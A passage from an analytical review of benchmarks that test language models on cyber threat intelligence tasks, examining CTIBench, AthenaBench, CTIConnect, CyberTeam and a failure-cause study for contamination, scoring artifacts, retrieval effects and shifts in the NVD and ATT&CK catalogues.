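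More recently, Yang and colleagues built a second root-cause test, CWE-Prediction, from 2025 CVE records and GitHub security advisories from 2024 and 2025. All 17 models they tested did worse on it than on CTIBench, by between 2.7 points (GPT-5) and 11.5 points. Contamination could produce such a drop, but Llama 3.1 8B also lost 5.8 points, and its training data end in December 2023, before the records used in either test. The new questions are therefore probably harder for some other reason, perhaps because of the GitHub advisories. Overall, there is little direct evidence that contamination has raised CTIBench scores much, although none of these comparisons could rule out an increase of a few points.

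### What Minerva trained on

Some developers also train models on the benchmark's tasks. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same lead author as CTIBench, turned public sources into 32,000 training questions. The model tries each question several times, a program compares its attempts with the reference answer, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If every attempt falls short, the method can also show the answer to a copy of the model, ask it for a justification, and train the model on that justification.

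The researchers count 6,696 questions that ask for the CWE entry of an NVD record, 1,900 for its CVSS rating, 7,780 for the ATT&CK technique in a scenario and 779 for the group behind some described behaviour. These make up 54% of the training set and closely resemble four of CTIBench's five tasks. The rest cover mitigations, tactics, detection rules and CAPEC attack patterns. The vulnerability records date from before 2025, so they may include some that CTIBench uses. For the vulnerability tasks, the researchers tested on AthenaBench, a successor to CTIBench with an emphasis on 2025 records, but they concede that overlap is hard to eliminate fully.

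They tested four small models before and after training, on four tasks that match the training and eight that do not.

| Starting model | Gain on matching tasks (points) | Gain on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.5 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.7 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.4 | 25.9 |

The researchers conclude that the gains are largest on the matching tasks, but this is true only of the Llama models. The Qwen models had not previously been trained to follow instructions, so they probably gained a lot just by learning the required answer format. Formatting may also explain much of the change in Llama 3.2 3B, whose severity score rose from 2.8 to 77.1. Llama 3.1 8B is the most informative case because it could already handle most of the formats, and it gained almost five times as much on the matching tasks as on the others. A high score on a task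 that a model has practised is therefore a poor guide to its performance on other threat intelligence work.

### CTIBench scores in companies' claims

In April 2025, *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* (Burzstein and Tishchenko, 2025) reported that Google's model beat other models by at least 11% on CTIBench's knowledge questions and 10.5% on root-cause mapping. Kassianik and colleagues list its scores as 86.3% on the knowledge questions and 86.1% on root-cause mapping. Google attributed the lead to the model's connection to Google Threat Intelligence and OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software.

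That explanation weakens the comparison. Some OSV records include the CWE type, so the system might have been able to look up answers that the other models had to work out. Google did not say in the announcement whether it blocked such records during the test. Looking up answers is a legitimate strength in a product, and the score is reasonable evidence that Sec-Gemini can answer questions about known vulnerabilities. It is weaker evidence that the system understands the nuances of vulnerability descriptions, which is what Google says root-cause mapping tests. To test that understanding, Google could have run the system on flaws not yet in its databases or given the competing models the same search tools.

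Two months later, DrScott (2025), a Google employee, reported 88.5% and 84.6% for SecLM, the platform behind Google's commercial security products, in the post *Fueling AI Innovation in SecOps Products*. DrScott credits better retrieval and tells customers that they now get "better answers to a wider variety of complex security questions". The scores could support that claim for questions about the catalogues, but they don't measure how well SecLM handles a customer's own alerts.

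Cisco's claims are more modest. Kassianik and colleagues reported that the first Foundation-Sec model, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on root-cause mapping by 72.0% to 70.9%. The standard deviations over ten runs were 1.7 and 1.0 points, so it is safer to say that the two models did about equally well. That would still be a useful result, since a small model is cheaper to run and a company can keep it on its own machines.

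The later reasoning model scored 75.3% on root-cause mapping, the highest in Cisco's comparison and ahead of GPT-5. More than a quarter of the roughly two million examples in its first stage of training concerned cybersecurity, including questions about CVE, ATT&CK and CWE. It also scored 70.4% on CWE-Prediction, level with GPT-5's 70.1%, which suggests that it did more than memorize old answers. But its advantage was limited to classifying vulnerabilities. It trailed GPT-5 on the other three CTIBench tasks, and it scored 41.1% on Cisco's own multi-step reasoning test, against GPT-5's 64.3%.

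Developers also choose which tasks to report. Both Google posts use only the knowledge questions and root-cause mapping. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) follows Google in using these two tasks to compare its CyberPal 2.0 models with Sec-Gemini, and reports that the largest CyberPal model beats Sec-Gemini on root-cause mapping. Kassianik and colleagues had a good reason to use the same two tasks, since their model was not trained to follow instructions and could not reliably do the others. But these tasks mostly test catalogue facts and the classification of software flaws. A model could lead on both and still be poor at working out from a report what an intruder did or who was responsible.

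## AthenaBench: questions refreshed from live databases

Fixed questions like CTIBench's lose value as newer models train on them and on the catalogues behind them. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with software that downloads recent entries from the NVD and ATT&CK and turns them into new questions. The team comes from the Rochester Institute of Technology and the company Athena Security Group and includes three of CTIBench's four authors.

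AthenaBench keeps CTIBench's five tasks and adds a sixth, mitigation, in which the model recommends defences against an attack. Of its 8,100 questions, 3,000 test general knowledge, 2,000 root-cause mapping, 2,000 severity prediction, 500 technique extraction, 500 mitigation and 100 attribution. The software can refresh the 5,000 questions on root-cause mapping, severity prediction, technique extraction and mitigation with little human help, but people need to check the general knowledge and attribution questions. All the scores in the paper come from one snapshot, with data up to July 2025.

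### What the filters remove

For the vulnerability tasks, the software collects the NVD records from a chosen period and uses them as CTIBench does. For the technique and mitigation tasks, it collects ATT&CK entries, and GPT-5 rewrites each one as an attack scenario of two or three sentences. The reference answer is the technique's identifier or MITRE's list of mitigations for it. The software uses several filters to select the records for these questions.

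| Filter | Tasks | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Published from January to July 2025 | Root cause, severity | Older vulnerability records |
| Exactly one CWE entry | Root cause | Flaws with several listed types or none |
| At least 25 words (30 for severity) | Root cause, severity | Short descriptions |
| No identical descriptions | Root cause, severity | Repeated text, usually leaving one copy |
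| Valid CVSS version 3.1 rating | Severity | Records with no rating or only other versions |
| Created or modified from January 2024 to July 2025 | Technique, mitigation | ATT&CK entries with no edits in that period |

The date window excludes vulnerabilities that a model with older training data could have memorised, but a new record often describes a familiar type of mistake. The paper's sample question is about a WordPress plugin that is "vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery", and the reference answer, CWE-352, has the same name. The dates are also not fully reliable. Gooding (2026) reports in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* that MITRE has acknowledged wrong publication times in 87% of its recent CVE records and plans to retire the system responsible in 2027. Errors of a few days would affect only records near the start or end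 of a seven-month window.

The one-CWE rule gives each question a single reference answer. It also removes flaws that result from two combined mistakes, and probably many on which experts disagree, because a record has two CWE entries if the submitter and NIST chose different ones. The remaining questions are therefore likely to be easier than questions drawn from all new vulnerabilities.

Short descriptions often lack the detail needed to classify a flaw, so removing them makes the test fairer. But analysts still have to deal with those flaws, and AthenaBench can't measure how well a model would help with them. The duplicate filter only catches identical text, so two records that differ only in the name of the plugin both stay. A model that gets one right will probably get the other right, so the 2,000 questions provide less independent evidence than 2,000 unrelated questions would.

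No filter can add what the NVD lacks, such as malicious packages, which rarely have CVE numbers.

### Edited entries and new attacks

The ATT&CK window has a more basic problem, because it includes any entry that MITRE edited during the period. MITRE calls changes as small as a corrected typo or web address "patches", and these leave an entry's version number the same but can change its modification date. *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), MITRE's page for technique T1685, lists a creation date of 14 April 2026 and a modification date of 11 September, but the version is still 1.0. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) marks other techniques as patches too.

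A new entry can describe old behaviour. MITRE created T1685, which covers attackers who disable security software, when it reorganised the catalogue. The entry's examples include the Conficker worm from 2008, the Stuxnet worm from 2010 and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid. The sentence about Stuxnet is identical to the one in an older entry, *Impair Defenses*.

The window probably excluded only a minority of techniques. Alam and colleagues describe making one question from each selected technique, so 500 questions would need 500 techniques. That is 72% of the 697 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE counted in its company-network catalogue in April 2026. By October the total had grown by only nine. At a similar rate, most of the 500 must have qualified through edits to existing pages. A test of new attacks would have to select attacks by when they happened rather than by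 when a technique's page was last edited.

The window doesn't prevent contamination in these tasks either, although Alam and colleagues give that as one of its purposes. Training data collected years ago may cover a technique well even if MITRE edited its entry last month. GPT-5's rewriting is probably better protection because it makes the original wording harder to recognise.

### Scores and sampling error

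The researchers tested twelve models. The newest were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, so today's models may score considerably better.

| Task (score in %) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 85.2 | 89.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Technique extraction | 51.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Root-cause mapping | 71.3 | 71.2 | 71.6 | – |
| Mitigation (F1) | 20.2 | 28.4 | 32.6 | 51.9 |
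| Severity prediction | 84.7 | 85.4 | 85.4 | – |
| Attribution | 35.0 | 31.0 | 39.0 | 63.0 |

The knowledge scores of GPT-5 and Gemini are probably slightly inflated. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and GPT-5 and a Gemini model tried to answer them. People reviewed only the questions that either model got wrong, and removed 279 as ambiguous or lacking context. An ambiguous question that both models happened to answer correctly stayed in the test. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may have a modest advantage on tasks whose text it generated. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios for technique extraction but scored level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its advantage on that task can't have been large.

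In root-cause mapping, GPT-5 scored 72.8% on CTIBench's records from 2024 and 71.6% on AthenaBench's from 2025, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4's score fell much further, from 72.0% to 63.1%, although its training data ended before either set. If memorised records had inflated the CTIBench scores, GPT-5's score should have fallen more than GPT-4's. Differences in the prompts or the version of GPT-4 may explain part of its drop.

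The severity scores look high mainly because of how they are scaled. The researchers divide the average error by 7.7, the difference between the highest and lowest ratings in the data, and subtract the result from 1. GPT-5's score of 85.4% therefore means an average error of 1.12 points, about the same as the best model's 1.09 on CTIBench in 2024. A model that always answered 6.15, the middle of the range, would score at least 50% because it would never be wrong by more than 3.85 points.

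With only 100 attribution questions, GPT-5's score of 39% has a standard error of √(0.39 × 0.61 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 29% to 49%. GPT-5 identified the correct group in four more reports than GPT-4o. The evidence that GPT-5 is better would be strongest if it identified every group that GPT-4o did, plus those four. Even then, if two equally good models differed on only four reports, one of them would get all four right one time in eight.

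Scores on the attribution test can vary widely depending on which reports are used. GPT-5 scored 30% on the 50 public reports and 39% on all 100, which implies 48% on the other 50. Someone who tests a new model on the public half and gets 40% might conclude that it beats GPT-5 if they compare it with the 30%, or that it about matches GPT-5 if they compare it with the 39%.

The benchmark's combined score, 66.1% for GPT-5, is a simple average of the six task scores, so each attribution report counts 30 times as much as a knowledge question. This keeps the large tasks from outweighing attribution, but it makes the combined score depend on how the researchers divided the benchmark into tasks. A later re-test found only weak agreement between AthenaBench's and CTIBench's rankings of models.

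### What web search added

Alam and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a web search tool for three tasks. They left out the two vulnerability tasks, where the model could have looked up the NVD record. The attribution score rose by 24 points and the mitigation score by 19.3, but the technique extraction score rose by only 3.6. The attribution gain is about three and a half standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The technique extraction gain amounts to 18 questions out of 500 and could be due to chance.

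The researchers credit search with improving both factual retrieval and reasoning. They had rewritten the source texts to make the answers harder to find with a simple search, but their own examples suggest that such a search could often still find them. In one mitigation question, an attacker plugs a TinyPilot, a small device for controlling a computer remotely, into a workstation. Without search, GPT-5 recommended network segmentation. With search, it recommended limiting hardware installation, which was the reference answer, and cited the ATT&CK page for the technique. The answer key consists of the mitigations listed on such pages.

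The attribution example also contains good search terms. GPT-5 removed the group's name from the report but left in the names of three pieces of malware and several of the attackers' domains. A search for "TOUGHPROGRESS" could lead directly to a report that names APT41. Analysts also use malware names and domains as evidence, so including them is fair. But Alam and colleagues describe the task as inferring the group from a pattern of behaviour, and a model can answer this question without making that inference.

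The differences between tasks fit the retrieval explanation. The technique and mitigation questions come from the same kind of ATT&CK entry, and GPT-5 recognised the technique 76% of the time without search. Its low mitigation score probably means that it didn't know which defences MITRE lists for each technique, or recommended others. Network segmentation, for instance, could stop an attacker from reaching the TinyPilot, but it gets no credit if it isn't on MITRE's list. Search supplies the list, but it helps much less with technique extraction, where the main difficulty is recognising what the attacker did.

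Finding the right page is still a useful skill, and 63% is the more relevant figure for an analyst whose model can search the web. But GPT-5 missed 37 of the answers even though all 100 reports came from public sources. For an attack that nobody has published, a model has no page to find, and the 39% may be closer to what it would achieve. Even that could be too high if GPT-5 had seen some of the reports in training. The researchers could learn more by recording which pages the model opened and repeating the test with the source reports and ATT&CK blocked.

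### CTIConnect and controlled retrieval

*CTIConnect*, which the opening example followed, makes it easier to separate retrieval from reasoning because the researchers decide what the model can search. In four of its nine tasks, the model must link an entry in one catalogue to an entry in another. In two, it must label the behaviour or flaws in a report with ATT&CK or CWE entries. In the other three, it must combine reports into a profile of an attacker, a history of a malware family or a timeline of a campaign.

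Cheng and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the model answers from memory. In the second, plain search, it receives the passages whose wording is most similar to the question. The third uses a search method adapted to each group of tasks. To link catalogues, the model first restates the description in the vocabulary of the target catalogue. To label a report, it splits the text into separate actions and searches for each one. To combine reports, the system replaces aliases with a standard name, then looks for other reports that mention the same attackers, malware or flaws.

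| Average score of ten models | From memory | Plain search | Adapted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking catalogue entries | 4.5% | 65% | 97% |
| Labelling reports | 49% | 54% | 58.5% |
| Combining reports | – | 48% | 55% |

The adapted search nearly solves the linking tasks but adds only four or five points to scores for labelling reports. Plain search can lower scores, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to models' tendency to copy wrongly retrieved entries into their answers. When labelling techniques, GPT-5 scored 83% from memory, 74% with plain search and 90% with the adapted search.

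They also examined how models used search results in 100 selected cases. When the search returned the right evidence, the strongest models answered correctly 89% of the time and the weakest 61%. When it returned the wrong evidence, GPT-5 still scored 42% and the smallest Llama model 18%. AthenaBench combines these two abilities in a single web-search score.

Having several sources helps most when a system combines their reports. In a case study, Cheng and colleagues started from a 2023 report on the Magniber ransomware. The system found a 2017 report about attacks on South Korean users and a 2021 report about a different exploit, both of which plain search missed. Together, the reports showed that the malware had been in use for six years. An analyst could not have learned this from any single report in the set, so the task tests the ability to combine reports, which AthenaBench's short scenarios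 do not test.

But the low scores from memory on the linking tasks seem unreliable as a measure of what models know. GPT-5 scores only 15% on root-cause mapping in CTIConnect, against 71.6% in AthenaBench, although the task in both is to find the CWE entry that fits a CVE description. Since the model is the same, the choice of questions, the prompt or the scoring must account for most of this gap. Another linking task is to name a CVE record that exemplifies a given weakness. Many records can fit, so a model may name a valid example that doesn't match the reference answer. The improvement from 4.5% to 97% therefore probably overstates how much search would help an analyst.

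Cheng and colleagues argue that their results should hold for future threats because scores on the older and newer halves of the data typically differ by no more than two points. But scores for labelling techniques were five points lower on the newer half in all three conditions. With 24 questions in one half and 36 in the other, that difference could easily be due to chance. More importantly, neither half includes attacks without a catalogue entry.

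### NIST's backlog and the vulnerability questions

A refreshed benchmark needs a steady supply of new reference answers, and the NVD has had trouble providing them. A backlog of records without added details began building up in early 2024. NIST never cleared it, despite processing 45% more records in 2025 than in any earlier year. In April 2026, Harold Booth of NIST told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported more than 100,000 new records for the year by mid-November. NIST processed only about two-fifths as many in all of 2025.

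Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to records of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software used by the US federal government, and flaws in "critical software", according to its *CVEs and the NVD Process*. Critical software includes operating systems and identity and access management systems, as Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) explains. NIST also moved the backlog of records from before March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can ask NIST to process a particular record, but it promises to do so only as resources allow.

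These changes could alter AthenaBench's scores without any change in the models:

- **Missing CWE entries:** A record that arrives without a CWE entry now fails the one-CWE filter unless NIST gives it priority, so the questions will lean towards submitters who supply the label themselves.
- **Different labels:** NIST chooses from a selected subset of CWE, while submitters can use the whole list of more than 900 entries. If they choose more specific entries, a model that gives NIST's broader one will be wrong more often.
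- **Hidden disagreements:** If NIST no longer adds a second CWE entry, a disputed record may have only one. It would pass a filter that previously removed it, and the test would become harder.
- **Missing severity ratings:** Because NIST no longer routinely adds its own score to the submitter's, a flaw that its submitter rated only under version 4 would usually drop out of AthenaBench's severity task.

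An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model agrees with 75% of NIST's labels and 65% of submitters' labels. If NIST's share of the labels falls from 80% to 40%, the model's score falls from 73% to 69%. With 2,000 questions in each version of the test, this drop is nearly three standard errors and would look like a real decline in ability.

When an old record is edited, NIST now re-examines it only if the agency knows that the change materially affects the details NIST added. A benchmark could therefore pair a corrected description with a label that fitted the original.

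The quality of the records may also fall. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog found AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from one code repository, yet the records had reached the NVD. A plausible invented description with one CWE entry would pass AthenaBench's filters. A model could still classify it correctly, so the score might not change even though the question would be about a flaw that doesn't exist.

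Automation might eventually relieve the shortage. In August 2026, NIST asked for public comments by 13 October on how to use AI in the NVD (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). If language models choose the CWE entries, a benchmark would partly measure how well one model agrees with another. People would need to check a sample of the labels to find out whether the models were agreeing on correct answers.

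### ATT&CK revisions and the technique questions

MITRE's revisions affect the answer key more directly. In one of AthenaBench's sample questions, an attacker stops the security software on a Windows server, and the reference answer is T1562, Impair Defenses. The April 2026 version of ATT&CK merged that entry into T1685 and gave its other sub-techniques new identifiers, according to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a security company's guide for its customers. A model with up-to-date knowledge would now answer T1685 and be marked wrong under the original key. On a refreshed test, a model from 2025 would give the old identifier and lose the point, even if it understood the attack equally well.

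Each such question is worth 0.2 percentage points of the technique score. A table mapping old identifiers to new ones would fix the simple cases, though someone would have to check entries that MITRE had merged or split.

Smaller edits can also change scores on the mitigation task. One sample question, about an attacker who schedules a malicious program, has four correct mitigations. If MITRE added a fifth, the F1 score of a model that gave the original four would fall from 100% to 89%.

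Some revisions improve coverage. For example, a refresh could turn the AI-related techniques from the October 2026 version into questions. But if only nine of the 500 questions covered new techniques, in line with the catalogue's net growth since April, a model could miss them all and lose less than two points. Scores on these questions would need to be reported separately, and nine questions would be too few for a precise estimate.

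Developers can check how much a refresh has changed the test by running the same model on the old and new versions. An open-weight model such as Llama is best for this because its files stay the same, while a company may update a model it offers online. If Llama's score falls by four points, the test or its labels have probably changed, so a similar fall for a newer model doesn't suggest that the newer model has become worse. But the change in Llama's score can't be used to correct every other model's score, because a new identifier has a different effect on a model that learned the old one than on a model that knew neither.

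## CyberTeam: many sources, and a test of unfamiliar threats

CTIBench and AthenaBench take nearly all their questions from a few public catalogues. CyberTeam, the benchmark by Meng and colleagues, draws on 23 sources, which seems the obvious way to widen coverage. It has 452,293 questions, almost a hundred times as many as CTIBench. It tests models on the work of "blue teams", the people who defend an organisation's systems, from the first suspicious trace to the final patch.

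### Thirty tasks in a chain

| Stage | Tasks | Questions | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 9 | 137,184 | Identifies the malware, infrastructure, victims, campaign and attacker |
| Behaviour analysis | 9 | 130,365 | Reconstructs what the attacker did and matches it to known techniques |
| Prioritisation | 7 | 118,482 | Rates the flaw with CVSS |
| Response | 5 | 66,262 | Recommends a response plan, settings, patches and advisories |

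The stages form a chain in which later tasks use the results of earlier ones. For example, the model examines which files and processes the attacker touched before it judges how complex the attack was. Tasks within a stage can often run in parallel.

Meng and colleagues put attribution first because they think a good response plan requires knowing the attacker. This order suits well-documented groups better than new ones, because if nobody has described a group before, there is no name to pass from the first stage to the next. Some responses also don't require attribution. The engineering firm in the opening example could disconnect its server without knowing who controls sync.example.

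The number of questions also overstates the amount of evidence, because one record can supply questions for many tasks. The researchers merge entries that share an identifier, such as a CVE number, and reports with nearly identical text, but they let a report count once for each task it suits. The largest task has 28,292 questions, so if each record yields one question per task, about 28,000 records would be enough for the whole benchmark. Six prioritisation tasks cover separate parts of a CVSS rating and have between 17,075 and 18,736 questions each, which suggests that they mostly reuse the same CVE records. A model that misunderstands one description could therefore lose points on several tasks.

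### What the 23 sources record

| Type of source | Number | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability and exploit databases | 4 | CVE, NVD, VulDB, Exploit-DB |
| Software makers' advisories and bug reports | 5 | Microsoft, Oracle, Apache, two from Red Hat |
| Vulnerability scoring schemes | 2 | CVSS, EPSS |
| Catalogues of weaknesses, attacks and defences | 4 | CWE, CAPEC, ATT&CK, D3FEND |
| Platforms for sharing threat data | 5 | VirusTotal, OTX, MISP, IBM X-Force, CISE |
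| Security companies' reports | 3 | Mandiant, Recorded Future, Unit 42 |

The first three types, which make up 11 of the 23 sources, deal with software vulnerabilities. Several other sources depend on them. Meng and colleagues mention CVE records when describing how they used 15 of the 23 sources.

These sources often give different information about the same flaw. If the flaw in the engineering firm's file-transfer program were real, the NVD might give its severity, Exploit-DB the code that exploits it, and EPSS the probability that someone will exploit it soon. The software maker's advisory would name the patch. A benchmark that uses all four can include more varied questions about the flaw than one that uses only the NVD, but those questions still cover only one attack route.

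The researchers give the number of questions for each task but not for each source, so the share that comes from vulnerability records is uncertain. All the prioritisation tasks use CVSS concepts, and three of the response tasks concern patches, patching tools and advisories. Together these ten tasks have 164,097 questions, 36% of the total. Some other tasks probably use vulnerability records too.

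The sharing platforms and company reports do add other kinds of evidence. Since feeds overlap so little, combining several probably adds many new malicious addresses and files. But a thousand new addresses may all belong to familiar phishing campaigns. Measuring coverage would require counting questions and reporting accuracy by type of attack, but CyberTeam's main results are by task.

### Phishing and the "attack vector" questions

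One task, with 17,448 questions, has a name that suggests such a breakdown. It asks for the attack vector, but in the narrower CVSS sense. Another 17,075 questions ask whether the attack needs a user to do something. Even the two answers together don't identify phishing:

| Attack | CVSS attack vector | User action |
|---|---|---|
| An emailed document exploits a flaw in a word processor | Local | Required |
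| An emailed link opens a page that exploits a browser flaw | Network | Required |
| A search result opens the same page | Network | Required |
| An emailed link opens a fake login page | No software flaw to rate | – |

The first two attacks are phishing but have different vectors. The second and third have the same rating, although only the second is phishing. The fourth does not fit any of these tasks, and a supply-chain compromise through a malicious update may not either.

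CyberTeam also uses "attack vector" in the ordinary sense. It instructs models to include the attack vectors when they summarise a report, and gives phishing and supply chain as examples. But this summary is an intermediate step and isn't scored in the attack-vector task.

Phishing can appear elsewhere in the benchmark. In the first CyberTeam paper, *Benchmarking LLMs in an Embodied Environment for Blue Team Threat Hunting*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method with an emailed invoice that starts a malicious script. Their worked answer includes the ATT&CK identifier for a spearphishing attachment, but also a CVE number and a Microsoft patch, although no software flaw appears in the incident log. An answer format with a slot for a vulnerability may lead a model to supply one even when the evidence points only to a deceptive email.

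### Open-ended prompts and the standard workflow

Meng and colleagues mainly tested whether models do better with a prescribed procedure. In the open-ended conditions, they gave a model five or ten worked examples, asked it to reason step by step, or asked it to explore several lines of reasoning and choose the best. In the standard workflow, the model still decided which tasks to perform at each stage, but it completed each task with a set sequence of modules for steps such as extracting names, retrieving documents and summarising them.

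| GPT-5.1's score (%) | Five examples | Best open-ended prompt | Standard workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response playbook | 74.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| Security settings | 71.6 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| Patch code | 59.7 | 77.6 | 88.7 |
| Patching tool | 80.7 | 91.4 | 98.2 |
| Related advisory | 68.5 | 85.5 | 93.6 |

The playbook score is the share of cases in which the right playbook is among the model's first ten suggestions, so 92.7% doesn't mean that its first suggestion is usually right. Most of the improvement came from step-by-step reasoning, which scored 16 points higher than giving the model five examples. The workflow added only 2.2 points to that, with reported margins of 1.7 and 1.3 points on the two scores. It helped more with patch code, adding 11 points.

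CyberTeam attributes the gains to the structure of the workflow, but access to documents may explain much of them. All five response tasks use a retrieval module that searches an index of CVE entries, ATT&CK profiles, advisories and company reports, the same kinds of sources that supplied the benchmark. The paper's examples fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 gave generic advice about the LockBit ransomware when it reasoned step by step, while the workflow found a US government alert about it. For the MOVEit flaw, the workflow found the software maker's advisory. A fairer test of the workflow's structure would give the open-ended prompts the same search tool.

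Both examples also depend on someone having already published the answer, and the NVD published its record of the MOVEit flaw six days late. The 23 sources improve the score on attacks they describe, but the comparison can't show whether the sources cover enough attacks, because it uses the same questions in every condition.

In a smaller experiment, randomly changing 10% of the words or characters in the incident logs lowered scores by less than five points, while paraphrases that subtly shifted the context lowered them much more. The models may therefore depend on a report's usual wording. But a paraphrase that changes the context can also remove or distort the evidence, which would lower even a perfect analyst's score. The experiment also doesn't show how models handle new attacks, because it only changes the descriptions of known ones.

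The published figures also need checking. In the response-stage results, Llama 4 Scout scores exactly 10.0 points lower than Llama 3.1 in all 25 combinations of task and method. Two models tested separately would hardly ever differ by the same amount every time, so at least one set of scores probably contains an error. Meng and colleagues also write that Grok 4.1 scores over 90% on playbooks and over 92% on advisories, but the scores in their table are 85.9% and 81.6%. The errors may not affect GPT-5.1, but small differences between models or methods deserve little weight until someone repeats the test.

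### Sorting the failures

*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, which examines why models give wrong answers, provides more relevant evidence on unfamiliar threats. The researchers combined questions from CyberTeam, CTIBench and two other benchmarks with records from public threat databases. They tested eight general models, including GPT-5, and seven specialised security models on 28 tasks.

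A response plan or a detection rule has no single correct wording, so the researchers first had to decide which answers were failures. They measured each answer's similarity to a reference and grouped the answers into narrow score bands. People read a few answers from each band and set the passing and failing scores. A program applied these limits to the rest and returned borderline cases for people to check. In total, people inspected fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

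The researchers then read a sample of failures and listed the causes. A language model assigned each of the remaining failures to one of these causes or to "other", and people looked through the "other" group for causes to add. They repeated this until they found no new causes, and ended with 15.

For the final labels, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Llama 4 model each chose a cause, then chose again after being shown the others' choices. A person decided the cases where the models disagreed or changed their answers, which made up fewer than 1.8% of the total. Such rare disagreement over 15 subtle categories is surprising, and it may partly reflect habits the models share. The researchers warn that models tend to rationalise their own output, yet three of the four labelling models were also among those tested.

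To check the labels, the researchers compared how often each cause occurred with how often human annotators chose it. The rates were close. For unseen patterns, for example, they were 25.1% and 23.1%, compared with 18.3% when GPT-5 labelled the failures alone and 26.8% when Gemini did. But matching totals don't prove that the labels are right, because a method that wrongly added 100 cases to a category and wrongly left out another 100 would still produce the correct total.

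### Rare attacks and new attacks

Two of the 15 causes concern unfamiliar threats. In "distributional bias", the reference describes a rare type of attack and the model answers with a common one. For example, the model reports ransomware when the advisory describes malware that steals banking details. In "unseen pattern from emerging threats", the reference describes a new method and the model gives an old one. For example, it reports a conventional server exploit when the attacker abused a cloud service's programming interface.

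Both belong to a group of four causes that the researchers call constrained generalisation. In the latest version of the study, they give the rates as shares of the whole dataset:

| Cause of failure | General models | Security models |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional bias | 22.71% | 24.05% |
| Unseen pattern | 22.26% | 28.26% |
| Overfitted reasoning | 2.92% | 18.14% |
| Ignoring the affected environment | 7.75% | 14.29% |
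| Whole group | 33.72% | 31.05% |

The rows add up to far more than the group totals because one answer can have several causes, so they can't be added to get an overall failure rate. For security models, distributional bias and unseen patterns add up to 52.31%, against a total of 31.05%. If the total counts each answer once, at least 21.26% of the dataset must have both labels, which is almost nine-tenths of the cases of distributional bias. For general models, the share is at least half.

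Security models failed more often than general models on unseen patterns, which the researchers attribute to the security models' narrower training. Size may also matter, since several of the security models have only 7 to 13 billion parameters, while the general models include GPT-5. Comparing each security model with the general model it was built from would separate the effect of training from that of size.

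When later evidence reclassifies an attack, a model's failure on it may be counted under a different cause. If early reports blame a phishing email and later ones correct this to a supply-chain compromise, a model that still answers phishing has its failure attributed to "conflicting reports". This category was the most common single cause of failure among general models, at 25.44%. The researchers don't say how many of these cases involved phishing or supply chains, so the study gives no failure rate for either.

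More importantly, the rates are shares of all answers in the dataset, not just answers about new attacks. A rate of 22.26% means that about 22 of every 100 answers failed in this way, but the researchers don't report how many of the 100 questions concerned new threats. The models would have failed on about 74% of those questions if there were 30 of them, but about 28% if there were 80. Measuring how much accuracy falls when an attack is new would also require the corresponding failure rate for familiar threats.

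### Tests of the causes

The researchers also tried to test their explanations by altering details in the questions that they thought shouldn't affect the answer, such as the date or the victim's industry, while keeping the attacker's behaviour the same. A changed answer suggested that the model had relied on the wrong evidence. They then combined the answers to the different versions, giving less weight to uncertain answers.

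This improved the scores of all 15 models on every task. GPT-5's score rose from 0.892 to 0.913 for linking an attack to a group and from 0.679 to 0.767 for detecting planted evidence. The researchers conclude that the models failed because they relied on superficial patterns.

The results support this only in part. Combining several answers can cancel out random mistakes, whatever causes them. To check for this, the researchers could have asked the original question several times and combined those answers in the same way. Dates can also be real evidence, because an attack from 2015 can't be the work of a group that formed in 2020. The edits also preserve the attacker's behaviour, so they test whether a model ignores distractions in a known attack, not whether it can recognise a new one.

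A second experiment is more informative about unfamiliar threats. For each cause, the researchers designed two remedies, one changing what the model retrieved and the other changing its instructions. For unseen patterns, they supplied recent threat feeds and told the model to offer cautious hypotheses, mark what was unknown, and list evidence that could resolve it.

| Failure rate | No remedy | Better retrieval | Better instructions | Both |
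|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pattern, general models | 22.26% | 19.56% | 11.45% | 7.85% |
| Unseen pattern, security models | 28.26% | 24.12% | 14.56% | 11.25% |
| Outdated evidence, general models | 17.53% | 4.25% | 10.45% | 2.55% |

Better retrieval removed about three-quarters of the failures caused by outdated evidence, but only about an eighth of general models' failures on unseen patterns. If missing information were the main problem with new threats, fresh feeds should have helped more. Perhaps the feeds didn't cover these threats, or the models gave a familiar explanation despite having the right evidence.

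The instructions roughly halved the failures with unseen patterns, but it is unclear how many of the improved answers were correct. A model that says an attack may be new and lists what it doesn't know avoids the mistake of describing an old attack instead, so an analyst is less likely to waste time on the wrong theory. But the model may still have failed to work out what the attacker did.

### How new the "emerging" threats were

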